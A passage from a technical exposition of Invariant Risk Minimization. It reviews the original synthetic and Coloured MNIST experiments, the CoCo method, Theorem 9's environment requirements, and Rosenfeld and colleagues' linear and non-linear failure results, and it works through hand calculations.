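| 1 | 0.055 | 100,000 |
| 10 | 0.24 | 10 million |
| 100 | 0.80 | 1 billion |

Two environments identify the right predictor for every k, but λ has to grow with the square of k for IRMv1 to get equally close to it. These figures assume exact averages. Averages estimated from a finite sample contain errors, which a very large λ magnifies.

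### The synthetic experiments of 2019

Arjovsky and colleagues tested IRMv1 on an enlarged version of Example 1. They replaced X₁ and X₂ with ten covariates each, so d = 20 and ten of the covariates are spurious. They drew random Gaussian weights for the links from X₁ to Y and from Y to X₂. They trained on 1,000 samples from each of three environments, with the standard deviation e set to 0.2, 2 and 5.

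They ran eight variants, made up of every combination of three choices:

- The method saw either the covariates themselves or a scrambled version, in which an orthogonal matrix had mixed all twenty together.
- Either there were no hidden variables, or a hidden ten-dimensional variable influenced X₁, Y and X₂.
- The environment changed either the noise in the outcome, as in Example 1, or the noise in its effects.

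The comparison methods were ERM and ICP, which looks for subsets of covariates whose prediction errors have the same distribution in every environment. Each method was judged by the squared error in its weights on the causes and by the size of its weights on the effects, which should be zero.

IRM recovered the weights most accurately in all eight variants, and in most its errors were orders of magnitude smaller than ERM's. ICP rejected most of the covariates as possible causes, which kept its weights on the effects small but gave it large errors on the true causes.

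ICP has difficulty partly because of how the experiments are designed. In half of the variants, the noise in the outcome changes between environments, so even the correct set of causes leaves errors with a different spread in each one, and ICP rejects that set, as its criterion requires. In the scrambled variants, every measured covariate is a mixture of causes and effects, so no subset of them is free of spurious information. Scrambling doesn't affect the IRM condition, since a linear predictor on the scrambled covariates can undo the mixing.

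The experiment had ten spurious covariates but only three environments. Arjovsky and colleagues' general theorem requires far more environments, but they describe it as pessimistic and observe that two are often enough in practice. They suggest that this happens in problems where the average outcome for given features can match in two environments only if those features are the causal ones. The calculation for k records is one example. Each variant of the experiment is similar in that a single number, e, controls everything that changes between environments, but the hand calculation does not cover the experiment's random weights or hidden variable.

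### Coloured MNIST

The other experiment in the 2019 paper replaces the linear model with images and a neural network. Arjovsky and colleagues built Coloured MNIST in four steps:

1. Give each handwritten digit a preliminary label, 0 for the digits 0 to 4 and 1 for the digits 5 to 9.
2. Flip that label with probability 0.25 to get the final label.
3. Flip the final label with probability p to get the colour code.
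4. Colour the digit red if the code is 1 and green if it is 0.

p is 0.2 in one training environment, 0.1 in the other and 0.9 in the test environment. Knowing the digit perfectly gives the right label 75% of the time in every environment. Colour alone gives the right label 80% and 90% of the time in the two training environments, but only 10% of the time in the test environment.

The table gives the average accuracy and standard deviation over ten runs. The greyscale reference is a network that Arjovsky and colleagues trained with ERM on images without colour, so it could not learn the spurious relationship.

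| Method | Training accuracy (%) | Test accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4 ± 0.2 | 17.1 ± 0.6 |
| IRM | 70.8 ± 0.9 | 66.9 ± 2.5 |
| ERM on greyscale images | 73.5 ± 0.2 | 73.0 ± 0.4 |
| Best possible invariant predictor | 75 | 75 |
| Random guessing | 50 | 50 |

ERM's test accuracy is far below chance because it relies mostly on colour. Its training accuracy is above the 85% that colour alone gives on the pooled data. Using digit shape as well as colour cannot raise accuracy above 85%, because the best rule follows colour whenever the two disagree. The network therefore probably memorised some of the randomly flipped labels.

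IRM closes most of the gap to the greyscale network. Its accuracy still falls by 3.9 points between training and test, compared with 0.5 for the greyscale network, which suggests that IRM still uses colour a little. When Arjovsky and colleagues plotted the frequency of label 1 against the network's output, the curves for the environments were closer together than under ERM but separated at extreme outputs. They suspect there were too few examples at those extremes to estimate the small differences.

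According to Kamath and colleagues, the original network takes 2 × 14 × 14 = 392 inputs from a reduced image with two colour channels. There is still only one spurious dimension, because a single choice of red or green sets the colour of every pixel. Only p differs between environments, so it corresponds to s in Example 1.

Two environments are enough to rule out colour. Shape is exactly as reliable here as it was in the cow example, and colour is exactly as reliable as the background was, so a representation that keeps only shape passes the invariance test, while one that keeps colour fails.

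Arjovsky proves this as a theorem for problems in which a binary label has a discrete cause and a binary effect, and the covariates are any invertible function of the two. For almost every pair of flip rates, two environments are enough for the most accurate invariant representation to recover the cause, no matter how flexible Φ is. The result does not depend on the number of pixels. However, the theorem uses the full definition of invariance and exact probabilities, so it does not guarantee that IRMv1 will recover the cause from a finite set of images.

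The experiment also leaves some doubt about how much credit IRM deserves. Arjovsky and colleagues point out that another technique, matching each label's feature distribution across environments, could in principle solve Coloured MNIST equally well because the mix of digits never changes. That technique would fail if the mix changed.

The settings behind the original result came from a random search over 50 trials. *Fishr* (2021) lists them, including a penalty weight of about 91,257 that took effect after a warm-up of 190 of the 501 steps. Each step used all 25,000 images from each training environment.

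These results are from 2019, but researchers have kept using the test. *Meta-Learned Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021) reports 70.4% (standard deviation 0.9 points) for a modified form of IRM, and *How Does Distribution Matching Help Domain Generalization* (2024) uses the same flip rates and the same 501 full-batch steps. IRM's advantage over ERM depends on those flip rates. Kamath and colleagues had predicted that IRM would have problems with 10% label noise and colour flip rates of 0.2 and 0.25. *What Is Missing in IRM Training and Evaluation?* (2023) repeated the comparison with those settings and found IRMv1 clearly less accurate than ERM.

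The amount of data also matters, even with one spurious dimension. *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (2020) varied the number of training images in a version of Coloured MNIST where the colour is again an effect of the label. With 1,000 images, the test error was 77.1% for IRM and 78.0% for ERM, and with 5,000 the two were still almost equal. The gap became clear at 10,000 images, with errors of 60.4% for IRM and 74.7% for ERM. At 60,000, the errors were 32.8% and 72.0%.

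## Why each environment removes only one degree of freedom

A linear predictor on d covariates has d coefficients, and the IRMv1 penalty gives one equation per environment. The 2019 synthetic experiments therefore had three equations for 20 unknown coefficients. Two environments were enough in Example 1 because the usefulness of every spurious covariate depended on a single shared number. Without such structure, a few equations leave many predictors with zero penalty, and IRM can select one of them instead of the causal predictor.

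### The surface of zero penalty

Write the predictor as vᵀX, with one coefficient in v for each covariate. With squared error, the penalty in environment e is zero when

vᵀE[XXᵀ]v = vᵀE[XY],

where the averages are over that environment. This is a single quadratic equation. Its solutions form an ellipse if d = 2, the shell of an egg-like solid if d = 3, and a (d − 1)-dimensional ellipsoid in general.

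The ellipsoid passes through the zero predictor and the environment's own least-squares solution, and its centre lies halfway between them. It also contains the least-squares regression on every subset of the covariates. The equation only requires the products of each coefficient and its derivative to sum to zero, and in these regressions every product is zero, because covariates in the subset have a zero derivative and the rest have a zero coefficient. With 20 covariates there are 2²⁰ (about a million) such regressions, but they are only isolated points on a 19-dimensional surface.

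A predictor with zero penalty in m environments has to lie on all m ellipsoids. Each new ellipsoid generally removes one dimension, which leaves a surface of dimension d − m:

| Covariates d | Environments m | Dimension of what remains |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0 (isolated points) |
| 3 | 2 | 1 (a curve) |
| 20 | 3 | 17 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 990 |

Arjovsky and colleagues count the degrees of freedom in the same way. They add that the intersection can have several separate pieces, one of which contains the zero predictor, so the result can depend on where training starts.

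The count d − m is only a guide. There are fewer solutions than it suggests when the ellipsoids touch without crossing, as in Example 1, and more when the environments are too similar.

The leftover surface matters because IRM picks the point on it with the lowest training error. At the causal predictor, a small change in a cause's coefficient has no first-order effect on the training error, but a small change in an effect's coefficient does, because the effect carries information about the noise in the outcome. If the effects' coefficients can vary on the surface, moving along it in one direction or the other will usually lower the training error, in which case the causal predictor is not a local optimum of IRM's constrained problem.

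### Three covariates and two environments

Yin and colleagues draw the surface for a problem with two causes and one effect:

X₁ ← Gaussian(m₁, γ²)
X₂ ← Gaussian(m₂, γ²)
Y ← 3X₁ + 2X₂ + Gaussian(0, 1)
X₃ ← γY + Gaussian(0, γ)

The causal coefficients are (3, 2, 0). The first environment has m₁ = 2, m₂ = 0.5 and variance γ² = 2, and the second has m₁ = 3, m₂ = −0.3 and γ² = 0.5. In each environment, the predictors with zero penalty form an ellipsoid. The two ellipsoids meet in two closed curves, so infinitely many predictors have zero penalty in both environments.

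Yin and colleagues conclude that IRMv1 cannot identify the causal coefficients here. That is right, but the training error narrows the choice a great deal. Minimising it along the curves, with exact averages, gives the middle row of this table:

| Predictor | Coefficients on X₁, X₂ and X₃ | Total training error |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | 3, 2, 0 | 2.00 |
| IRM, constraint fully enforced | 2.93, 1.79, 0.03 | 1.94 |
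| ERM | 2.67, 1.65, 0.11 | 1.77 |

IRM does not recover the causal predictor, but it puts only about a quarter as much weight on the effect as ERM does. With too few environments, many wrong predictors are guaranteed to have zero penalty, but how far the selected one is from the causal predictor depends on the problem.

### One condition per covariate

CoCo, the method of Yin and colleagues, gets d conditions from each environment instead of one. It minimises

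(1/m) Σₑ ‖v ∘ ∇Rₑ(v)‖

where ∘ multiplies the two vectors entry by entry. In IRMv1, a positive product for one covariate can cancel a negative one for another, but CoCo needs every product to be zero.

With squared error, at most 2ᵈ points remain per environment, and these are exactly the regressions on subsets of the covariates. In the three-covariate problem, each environment has at most eight such points, and the two environments share only the zero predictor and the causal one.

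Methods between the two could divide the covariates into groups and require the products to sum to zero within each group. IRMv1 puts all d covariates in one group, while CoCo puts each in its own. Yin and colleagues prove that, for linear-Gaussian outcomes, CoCo's conditions identify the causal coefficients whenever IRMv1's penalty does (leaving aside the zero predictor), but that the converse is false.

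They compared the methods on five simulated problems, each with two environments of 10,000 samples. They set γ to 0.5 in one environment and 2 in the other, and ran each problem ten times. They supplied CoCo with the fact that X₁ was unrelated to the noise in the outcome. For IRMv1 they tried penalty weights of 2, 20 and 200 and reported the best result. The table gives the mean absolute error in the coefficients. The "summed" column gives results for a version of CoCo that uses the same fact about X₁ but adds the products together, so it has one condition per environment and no training-error term.

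| Problem | Measured covariates | ERM | IRMv1 | Summed | CoCo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Independent causes | 3 | 0.31 | 2.12 | 1.17 | 0.01 |
| 2. One cause acts partly through another | 4 | 0.16 | 0.01 | 0.53 | 0.02 |
| 3. As 2, with an extra direct cause and varying outcome noise | 4 | 0.32 | 0.02 | 0.51 | 0.01 |
| 4. One cause unmeasured | 3 | 0.19 | 2.17 | 1.31 | 0.01 |
| 5. Hidden common cause of Y and X₂ | 2 | 0.38 | 0.72 | 0.03 | 0.01 |

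The summed version fits the counting argument well. It has no training error to guide it, so it can stop at any point on the surface. Its error is 0.03 in problem 5, where two equations for two coefficients leave only isolated points, and at least 0.51 in the other four problems, which have more covariates than environments.

The IRMv1 column is harder to explain by counting. In problem 1, the causal predictor has zero penalty, so the predictor that minimises the IRMv1 objective cannot have a higher training error than the causal predictor. With these environments, this bound on training error limits the mean coefficient error to about 1.3. The reported error is 2.12, so training cannot have reached the minimum in most runs.

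Problem 5 also suggests that poor optimisation is a likelier explanation than too few environments for at least part of IRMv1's disadvantage in this comparison. Its two zero-penalty equations have four isolated solutions, and the causal predictor has by far the lowest training error of the four.

IRMv1 succeeded in problems 2 and 3, which have the most covariates. In both problems, the causes have the same distribution in both environments, and only the effect and the outcome noise change. Near the causal predictor, the two equations can therefore both hold only if the effect's coefficient is zero. They leave the other coefficients free, but minimising the training error sets those correctly.

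Yin and colleagues also trained neural networks. In a five-class problem with five causal inputs, three spurious ones and five environments, test accuracy was 51.0% for ERM, 75.9% for IRM, 91.4% for risk extrapolation and 91.6% for CoCo. A network given only the causal inputs reached 91.8%. On Coloured MNIST, CoCo reached 74.7% and IRM 46.5%, much lower than the 66.9% for IRM in the original IRM paper. IRM's test accuracy rose early in this longer training run and then fell, so the comparison depends partly on when training stops.

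### What CoCo needs in exchange

The zero predictor always satisfies CoCo's conditions, because each one only requires the product of a coefficient and a derivative to be zero. Yin and colleagues offer two remedies. If the user knows that some covariate is unrelated to the noise in the outcome, CoCo can require its derivative to be zero whatever its coefficient. Otherwise, CoCo can add the training error to the objective and reduce its weight during training. Too much weight brings back the spurious covariates, while too little can let the coefficients collapse to zero.

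The method also requires the noise in the outcome to be independent of the measured causes, so it fails when a hidden variable affects both a cause and the outcome. IRM's theory makes a similar assumption.

Finally, the causal covariates must be the only subset with stable regression coefficients. Yin and colleagues give an example in which X₁ and X₂ cause Y with coefficients 2 and 1.5, X₃ equals 0.5Y plus noise, and only the distributions of X₁ and X₂ change between environments. The regression on all three covariates has coefficients (1.6, 1.2, 0.4) in every environment, so CoCo cannot distinguish this predictor from the causal one. IRM would choose it because its squared error is 0.8, while the causal predictor's is 1. More environments of this kind would not help either method, because the relationship between Y and X₃ would stay the same in all of them.

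Checking directly for a second stable subset requires regressions on every subset of the covariates. Yin and colleagues propose a faster test of whether the environments are diverse enough. Their test requires a matrix to have rank d, and each known exogenous covariate (one unrelated to the outcome noise) adds only one row to that matrix per environment. The test therefore needs at least d environments if there is one such covariate, and at least 100 if there are ten and d = 1,000. Another of their guarantees assumes two separate interventions on every covariate, or 2d environments.

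These conditions are sufficient but not necessary. With X₁ as the known covariate, problems 1 and 4 passed the rank test with three environments and problem 5 passed with two, while problems 2 and 3 did not pass. Even so, CoCo recovered the coefficients in all five problems from two environments. Its guarantees still require more environments as covariates are added.

A later method, *Environment Invariant Linear Least Squares* (2023), also checks the selected covariates as a set. Its penalty is zero only if the same coefficients on those covariates give the least-squares fit in every environment. This again imposes a condition for each selected covariate instead of a single overall equation.

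### The theorem of 2019

Arjovsky and colleagues did prove that enough environments make linear IRM work. Their Theorem 9 assumes

Y = θᵀZ₁ + ε
X = S(Z₁, Z₂)

where θ is fixed, the noise ε has mean zero and is independent of Z₁, and Z₂ may be correlated with both Z₁ and ε. The predictor sees only X, a linear mixture of Z₁ and Z₂ from which a linear function can recover Z₁. In the simplest case, Z₁ contains the causes and Z₂ the effects.

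The theorem concerns a linear representation Φ of rank r, which keeps r independent features. If one final predictor is optimal on those features in every training environment, then it is also optimal in every possible environment, provided that the training environments are in "linear general position". That condition has two parts. The number of environments must satisfy

m > d − r + d/r

and for every non-zero vector x, the m vectors

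E[XXᵀ]x − E[Xε]

must span more than d − r dimensions. In other words, the environments have to differ in enough separate directions.

The proof is short. Let v be the coefficients of the learned predictor and v* those of the invariant one. If v is optimal on the features in environment e, then Φ sends the vector

qₑ = E[XXᵀ](v − v*) − E[Xε]

to zero. (This vector is half the gradient of the squared error at v.) All m of these vectors therefore lie in the part of the space that Φ discards, which has d − r dimensions. But if v differs from v*, general position makes them span more than d − r dimensions. This is a contradiction, so v must equal v*.

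The term d/r comes from counting free entries. The difference v − v* has d entries that could be chosen to make the m vectors line up. Confining those vectors to d − r dimensions imposes r(m − d + r) independent conditions. When that number exceeds d, which rearranges to m > d − r + d/r, there are generally too few free entries to satisfy the conditions. Arjovsky and colleagues also prove that the collections of covariance matrices that violate general position have measure zero. Environments drawn at random from a continuous distribution over all covariance matrices would therefore almost surely be in general position, but real environments may not vary so freely.

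| d | r | d − r + d/r | Fewest environments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 39 | 40 |
| 20 | 10 | 12 | 13 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,999 | 2,000 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 1,090 | 1,091 |
| 1,000 | 500 | 502 | 503 |

A higher rank reduces the number of environments needed because Φ discards less, which confines the vectors qₑ to a smaller subspace. With ten causes among 20 covariates, the representation that keeps exactly the causes has rank 10, so the theorem requires 13 environments. The 2019 synthetic experiments had those dimensions and used three environments.

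If irrelevant or duplicate covariates raise d to 1,000 while Φ still keeps ten features, the requirement rises to 1,091 environments. The original guarantee therefore needs more environments as covariates are added, even if the number of causes stays the same.

Rosenfeld and colleagues object that nothing in the IRM objective controls the rank of Φ, so the theorem guarantees nothing about the solution IRM actually finds. IRMv1 searches over single-feature representations, for which r = 1 and the theorem requires the most environments. Its solution may also have a decomposition of higher rank, but the objective does not require one.

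Their objection about images follows from the formula, since an image with many pixels but few underlying quantities has a large d and a small useful r. The theorem also gives only a sufficient number of environments and doesn't cover what happens with fewer. Rosenfeld and colleagues give a result for that case in a classification model.

Arjovsky and colleagues consider the theorem pessimistic because, they write, the number of environments required grows linearly with the number of parameters in the representation matrix. The requirement is milder than that, since it grows with d while the matrix has d² entries.

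Arjovsky and colleagues hoped to show that each environment also removes one degree of freedom when the representation is non-linear, but they could not state a suitable version of general position or prove it. Rosenfeld and colleagues argue that the degree-of-freedom intuition is wrong in the non-linear case.

### Adding effects until IRM fails

The following calculation shows that IRM fails without the sufficient condition in a problem where only the number of effects changes. The calculation is needed because IRM could still work when a sufficient condition is too demanding to meet. It assumes unlimited data and a fully enforced constraint, and readers can check every step by hand.

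Let X₁ be a cause with variance s, and let Y be X₁ plus noise of variance 1. There are k effects, each equal to Y plus its own independent noise of variance s. The two training environments have s = 1 and s = 4. In the farm example, harvest records would be less precise where rainfall varies more.

Give X₁ the coefficient a and the effects the coefficients b₁ to bₖ. Let B be the sum of the b's, let Q be the sum of their squares, and let t = a + B. The prediction f is then t·X₁, plus B times the noise in Y, plus the weighted noise of the effects. The two averages in the zero-penalty condition are

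E[f²] = s(t² + Q) + B²
E[fY] = st + B

so the condition E[f²] = E[fY] becomes

s(t² − t + Q) + B² − B = 0.

This has to hold for both s = 1 and s = 4. Subtracting one equation from the other gives

t² − t + Q = 0 and B² − B = 0,

so B is 0 or 1. The squared error of the predictor is

s(1 − t)² + (1 − B)² + sQ,

which simplifies to s(1 − t) + (1 − B)² once Q = t − t².

If B = 0, the error is s(1 − t) + 1. Its lowest value is 1, at t = 1, where Q = 0 and so every b is zero. This is the causal predictor, which predicts that Y equals X₁.

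If B = 1, the error is s(1 − t), so larger values of t are better. But k numbers that sum to 1 have squares that sum to at least 1/k, with equality when each is 1/k. Since t − t² is never more than 1/4, there is no solution with B = 1 when k is 1, 2 or 3. From k = 4 on, the best one has equal coefficients and

t = (1 + √(1 − 4/k)) / 2.

The average of s over the two training environments is 2.5, so this rival predictor's average training error is 2.5(1 − t). The causal predictor's error is 1 in every environment. IRM chooses the predictor with the lower training error. The table also shows the results in a new environment with s = 100.

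| Effects k | Rival's training error | IRM's choice | IRM's error at s = 100 | ERM's error at s = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | no rival | causal | 1 | 10.1 |
| 4 | 1.25 | causal | 1 | 9.6 |
| 5 | 0.69 | rival | 27.6 | 9.0 |
| 10 | 0.28 | rival | 11.3 | 6.4 |
| 100 | 0.03 | rival | 1.01 | 0.95 |

Adding a fifth effect raises IRM's error in the new environment from 1 to 27.6. The cause and the existing effects are unchanged, and the causal predictor still has zero penalty, but IRM no longer selects it because another predictor with zero penalty now fits the training data better. With five effects, IRM also does worse than ERM, whose error is 9.0.

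The average of k effects equals Y plus noise of variance s/k, so it gets closer to Y as k grows. On its own, this average would fail the invariance test, because its predictions vary slightly too much and the multiple of it that best predicts Y changes with s. The rival corrects this by subtracting a little of X₁. With five effects, its coefficients are −0.276 on X₁ and 0.2 on each effect. The excess noise and the correction both grow in proportion to s, so they cancel for every s.

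With 100 effects, the rival's error at s = 100 is hardly worse than the causal predictor's, but only as long as the effects still depend on Y. If a new environment fixed every effect at zero, the rival's error at s = 100 would be about 103, while the causal predictor's would still be 1. Adding effects makes the rival harder to detect by changing s, but leaves it just as dependent on them.

All the variables are Gaussian with mean zero, as in Example 1, so the rival satisfies the full definition of invariance as well as the IRMv1 condition. The gap between IRM and IRMv1 that Kamath and colleagues found therefore does not explain why the rival exists.

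### Different environments, not just more of them

Adding environments with other values of s would not remove the rival, because both brackets in its condition are zero and the condition therefore holds for any s. Training on environments with s = 1, 2, ..., 1,000 would give 1,000 equations with the same solutions as the first two. The rival's penalty would stay at zero, but its total training error would rise with the average of s, and this could change the predictor IRM chooses.

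The same fact can be stated in terms of Theorem 9. With five effects there are six covariates, and the formula requires only three environments for a representation of rank 5. But at the rival, the gradient points in the same direction for every s and changes only in length. The vectors qₑ therefore span one dimension however many environments there are. General position requires more than one, so the environments are not diverse enough even when there are three or more.

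One environment of a different kind is enough to remove the rival. Suppose that the noise in the effects has variance u, which no longer has to equal s. The zero-penalty condition becomes

s(t² − t) + uQ + B² − B = 0.

Adding an environment with s = 1 and u = 4 to the original two gives three independent equations in the three quantities t² − t, Q and B² − B, so all three must be zero. Q is the sum of the squared coefficients on the effects, so each of those coefficients must also be zero. This works for any k, so 100 effects need no more environments than five effects do.

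Kamath and colleagues studied more generally when two environments determine which representations IRM accepts across a whole family of environments. They showed that almost any two are enough for full IRM if the data are discrete and their probabilities are analytic functions (a strong form of smoothness) of the environment's parameters. For the linear version, their proof requires a continuous range of training environments.

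How smoothly the probabilities vary across environments matters. In one constructed family, they vary continuously but not smoothly, and training on infinitely many environments from one quarter of the range still gives the wrong set of invariant predictors for the rest. Even when two environments are enough to determine the set, it may contain an undesirable predictor, as it does with the averaged effects.

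The number of environments needed therefore depends on how many quantities vary separately between them. When one number controls all the effects, two or three environments can be enough for any k. If each effect has its own noise variance, which changes independently of the others, the condition contains a separate term for every squared coefficient. The same linear elimination then needs k + 2 independent equations, and so k + 2 environments, although fewer may be enough because squares cannot be negative.

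## How many environments are needed as spurious dimensions increase

In the regression problems so far, the number of environments needed ranged from two, regardless of k, to k + 2. Rosenfeld and colleagues found an exact threshold for a classification problem. When the covariates are a linear function of the underlying features, IRM recovers the invariant predictor if and only if m is greater than k. When the function is non-linear, they argue that IRM offers no real improvement on ERM.

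### The model

Each example has a label y, which is +1 with probability η and −1 otherwise. Given the label, the features are Gaussian:

invariant features: z_c ~ N(y·μ_c, σ_c² I)
spurious features: z_s ~ N(y·μₑ, σₑ² I)

The mean μ_c and variance σ_c² are the same in every environment, while σₑ² and the k entries of the vector μₑ can change. In the cow example, the spurious features might be the greenness, brightness and texture of the background, and μₑ would measure how strongly each is associated with cows in country e.

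The learner receives only x = f(z_c, z_s), where f mixes the features without losing information. Each environment has unlimited data, so any failure comes from the objective, not from small samples.

The right classifier makes the best use of z_c and ignores z_s. If a feature has mean y·a and variance v, each extra unit of it adds 2a/v to the log-odds of the label. A feature therefore satisfies IRM's invariance condition if a/v is the same in every training environment. IRM fails when a combination of spurious features has the same a/v in every training environment but not in other environments.

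### Two spurious dimensions

Suppose all the variances are 1, the labels are balanced, and there is one invariant feature with mean 1. A classifier that uses only this feature predicts the right label 84% of the time. The two training environments have spurious means (1, 0) and (0, 1).

Neither spurious feature passes the test alone, because each predicts the label in one environment and is useless in the other. But the combination (z₁ + z₂)/√2 has mean 1/√2 and variance 1 in both environments, so it passes. The best classifier on this combination and the invariant feature predicts the sign of

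z_c + (z₁ + z₂)/2.

Its training accuracy is 89%, and its training loss is lower than the invariant predictor's, so IRM selects it. ERM learns the same classifier because the two environments are mirror images and the pooled data give z₁ and z₂ equal weight, so IRM gives no protection here.

The table shows what happens as the spurious means change:

| Spurious means | Accuracy of the classifier IRM selects | Accuracy of the invariant predictor |
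|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) or (0, 1), training | 89% | 84% |
| (1, 1) | 95% | 84% |
| (1, −1) | 79% | 84% |
| (−1, 0) | 66% | 84% |
| (−1, −1) | 50% | 84% |
| (−2, −2) | 21% | 84% |

Relying on spurious features does harm only in some new environments. *Separating Shortcut Transition from Cross-Family OOD Failure in a Minimal Model* (Li, 2026) shows this for ERM with one invariant and one spurious covariate. In one of Li's settings, the invariant covariate predicts correctly 77.5% of the time and the spurious one does so 90% of the time in training, so ERM follows the spurious one. The spurious covariate predicts correctly 35% of the time in one test environment and 85% in another, so the same trained model fails in the first but outperforms the invariant predictor in the second.

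The combined feature satisfies the full definition of invariance because the log-odds given that feature are the same in both training environments. The classifier's loss is the same in both, so risk extrapolation would accept the classifier too.

### A third environment, then a third dimension

With a third training environment whose spurious means are (1, −1), IRM has to reject the combination (z₁ + z₂)/√2 because its best coefficient is no longer the same in every environment. That coefficient is √2 in the first two environments but zero in the third, where the combination has mean 0 and so carries no information about the label.

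With equal variances, a combination of spurious features passes only if it has the same mean in all three environments. The spurious features' means, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, −1), form a triangle, and a linear function that takes the same value at all three corners of a triangle is constant over the whole plane. Both spurious features must therefore have zero weight, so IRM returns the invariant predictor.

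Adding a third spurious dimension undoes this. Let the three means be (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (1, −1, 1). The first two entries are the same as before, but (z₁ + z₂ + z₃)/√3 has mean 1/√3 in all three environments. IRM uses this combination, and its training accuracy rises to 88%, but its accuracy is 50% again at test means of (−1, −1, −1). A fourth environment would rule out this combination if its mean lay outside the plane through the other three means.

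### The linear theorem

The general proof builds the misleading feature in the same way but lets the variances differ. It looks for a direction p of length 1 such that

p · μₑ = σₑ² μ̃ for every training environment e,

where μ̃ is a single positive number. The feature p · z_s then has mean y·σₑ²μ̃ and variance σₑ². The ratio of the two is μ̃ everywhere, so its best coefficient is 2μ̃ in every environment.

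Finding p means solving m linear equations in k unknowns. If m is at most k and the spurious means are linearly independent, a solution exists. Adding the resulting feature to the invariant ones gives the classifier more information about the label, which lowers its training loss. The invariant predictor therefore cannot minimise the IRM objective.

If m is greater than k, the equations generally have no solution. Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that, in this case, any linear representation that passes IRM's test with a nonzero final classifier must ignore the spurious features. The proof assumes that no environment's mean is a weighted average of the others, even with negative weights allowed, and that the variances meet a mild condition. Equal variances do not meet that condition, but the triangle argument covers them.

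Unlike Theorem 9 of the original paper, this result gives a threshold that does not depend on the number of covariates d, and it shows that IRM fails below that threshold.

The "if and only if" depends on the spurious means being linearly independent. Suppose they are all multiples of one vector, as when a single number controls how strongly every background feature goes with cows. Then two environments with different multiples are enough for any k when the variances are equal. A combination of spurious features with the same mean in both environments must have mean zero in both, and so in every environment whose spurious mean is a multiple of that vector. This agrees with the farm example, where two environments were enough to remove any number of harvest records.

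### How much the misleading feature matters

When the variances are all 1, μ̃ is the distance from the origin to the flat surface through the training means. In the two-dimensional example, this surface is the line through (1, 0) and (0, 1), which is 1/√2 from the origin. In three dimensions, it is a plane 1/√3 from the origin. Each new environment enlarges the surface and usually brings it closer to the origin. Once there are k + 1 environments, the surface fills the whole space, so the distance is zero.

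When the number of environments is far below the threshold, the misleading feature can be very strong. Rosenfeld and colleagues show that a classifier that uses only spurious features can pass IRM's test and still make fewer training errors than the invariant predictor. With balanced labels, it makes fewer errors in an environment if σₑμ̃ > ‖μ_c‖/σ_c.

Simulations with random spurious means tested how often this condition holds. With a spurious variance of 1, μ̃ was close to √(k − m). The spurious-only classifier stopped beating the invariant one when m reached about k minus the number of invariant features. With 100 spurious features and 10 invariant ones, this would require about 90 environments.

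The problem is less severe than the construction's k + 1 − m independent spurious directions suggest, because only one of them, p, affects the predictions. The others have mean zero in every training environment, so the classifier gives them no weight.

They also trained IRM on data from the model, with three invariant features and six spurious ones. The invariant features alone allowed 71.9% accuracy, while the spurious ones allowed 99.8% on data like the training data. They varied the number of training environments, with five runs that each used different spurious means. They then tested on unseen environments, once with the usual correlations and once with the spurious means reversed.

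With up to six environments, IRM behaved essentially like ERM, doing well in the unchanged test and very badly in the reversed one. With more than six, its accuracy in the reversed test improved greatly, coming close to that of the invariant predictor, as expected from the theorem.

In some runs, IRM found the invariant predictor with exactly six environments, even though, by the theorem, a misleading predictor scores better. Rosenfeld and colleagues suggest that with m = k the misleading solution is a single point, which the optimiser can easily miss. If so, IRM succeeded in those runs because the optimiser did not minimise the IRM objective. Training was also unstable and often collapsed to the ERM solution until they carefully tuned the penalty weight and the learning rate. The simulation confirms the threshold in a favourable setting, but it does not show that IRM reliably succeeds above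 it.

### The non-linear theorem

The linear threshold depends on Φ being linear. A more flexible Φ can treat different regions of the data differently, and Rosenfeld and colleagues use this freedom to build a predictor that looks invariant in training. It works as follows:

1. Put a ball around each training mean μₑ and another around its mirror image −μₑ, where the examples with label −1 are centred. Give each ball a radius of σₑ√(εk), where ε is a number greater than 1.
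2. If an example's spurious features fall inside any of the balls, Φ outputs the invariant features and replaces the spurious ones with zeros.
3. If they fall outside all the balls, Φ outputs every feature.
4. The final classifier uses ERM's weights on whatever it receives.

Inside the balls, the zeros cancel ERM's spurious weights and the result is exactly the invariant predictor. Outside them, the result is exactly ERM.

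Nearly all the training data fall inside when k is large. With unit variances, the squared distance of an example from its mean is k on average, with a standard deviation of √(2k). At ε = 2 the squared radius is 2k, which is 2.2 standard deviations above the average when k = 10 but 7.1 when k = 100. The theorem bounds the fraction of training data outside the balls by

p = exp(−k · min(ε − 1, (ε − 1)²) / 8),

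which is exp(−k/8) when ε = 2. This bound is loose, as a comparison with the exact probability that an example falls outside its own ball shows:

| k | Bound p at ε = 2 | Exact probability |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.29 | 0.029 |
| 50 | 0.002 | 0.00003 |
| 100 | 0.000004 | 0.00000001 |

The penalty shrinks with the square of p. With unit variances, k = 100 and spurious means of squared length 100, the bound in the proof puts it below 0.00000004. Even with a penalty weight of 100,000, it adds less than 0.004 to the objective.

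Suppose that k = 100 and that every entry of every environment's mean vector is an independent draw with mean 0 and variance 1. Each ball has a radius of about 14.1, and a typical training example is about 10 from the centre of its own ball. A new environment's mean is typically about 14.1 from each of the old means, so its examples are typically about 17.3 from each old mean. Most of these examples are outside every ball, so the predictor treats them as ERM would, even though the new environment comes from the same distribution as the old ones.

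If the new mean also reverses a combination of the training means strongly enough, the predictor's error rate can exceed 97.5% minus a small correction. This part of the theorem assumes that ERM's spurious weights work reasonably well in every training environment. Exactly reversing one training environment would do no harm, because the mirror-image balls cover that case.

The theorem extends to risk extrapolation. The constructed predictor's error rate can differ between training environments only because of the few examples outside the balls, so the variance of those error rates is at most p²/4.

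### What the non-linear theorem establishes

The theorem proves that a bad predictor with a very small penalty exists, but not that training finds it, and the accompanying experiment trains IRM only in the linear setting. To learn this predictor, a network would have to recover the underlying features, ignore the spurious ones inside 2m balls and use them everywhere else. Training would do little to favour this solution, because the constructed predictor can have a lower training loss than the invariant one only on examples outside the balls, which are fewer than four in a million at k = 100.

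A similar construction would work against almost any learning method, since a flexible enough function can match the right answer on the training data and behave differently elsewhere. But near-equality in the objective is still a problem for IRM, because if the penalty barely separates the two predictors, anything that favours the invariant one has to come from the network's architecture or training. In their conference talk, Rosenfeld and colleagues left open whether limiting the complexity of Φ would help.

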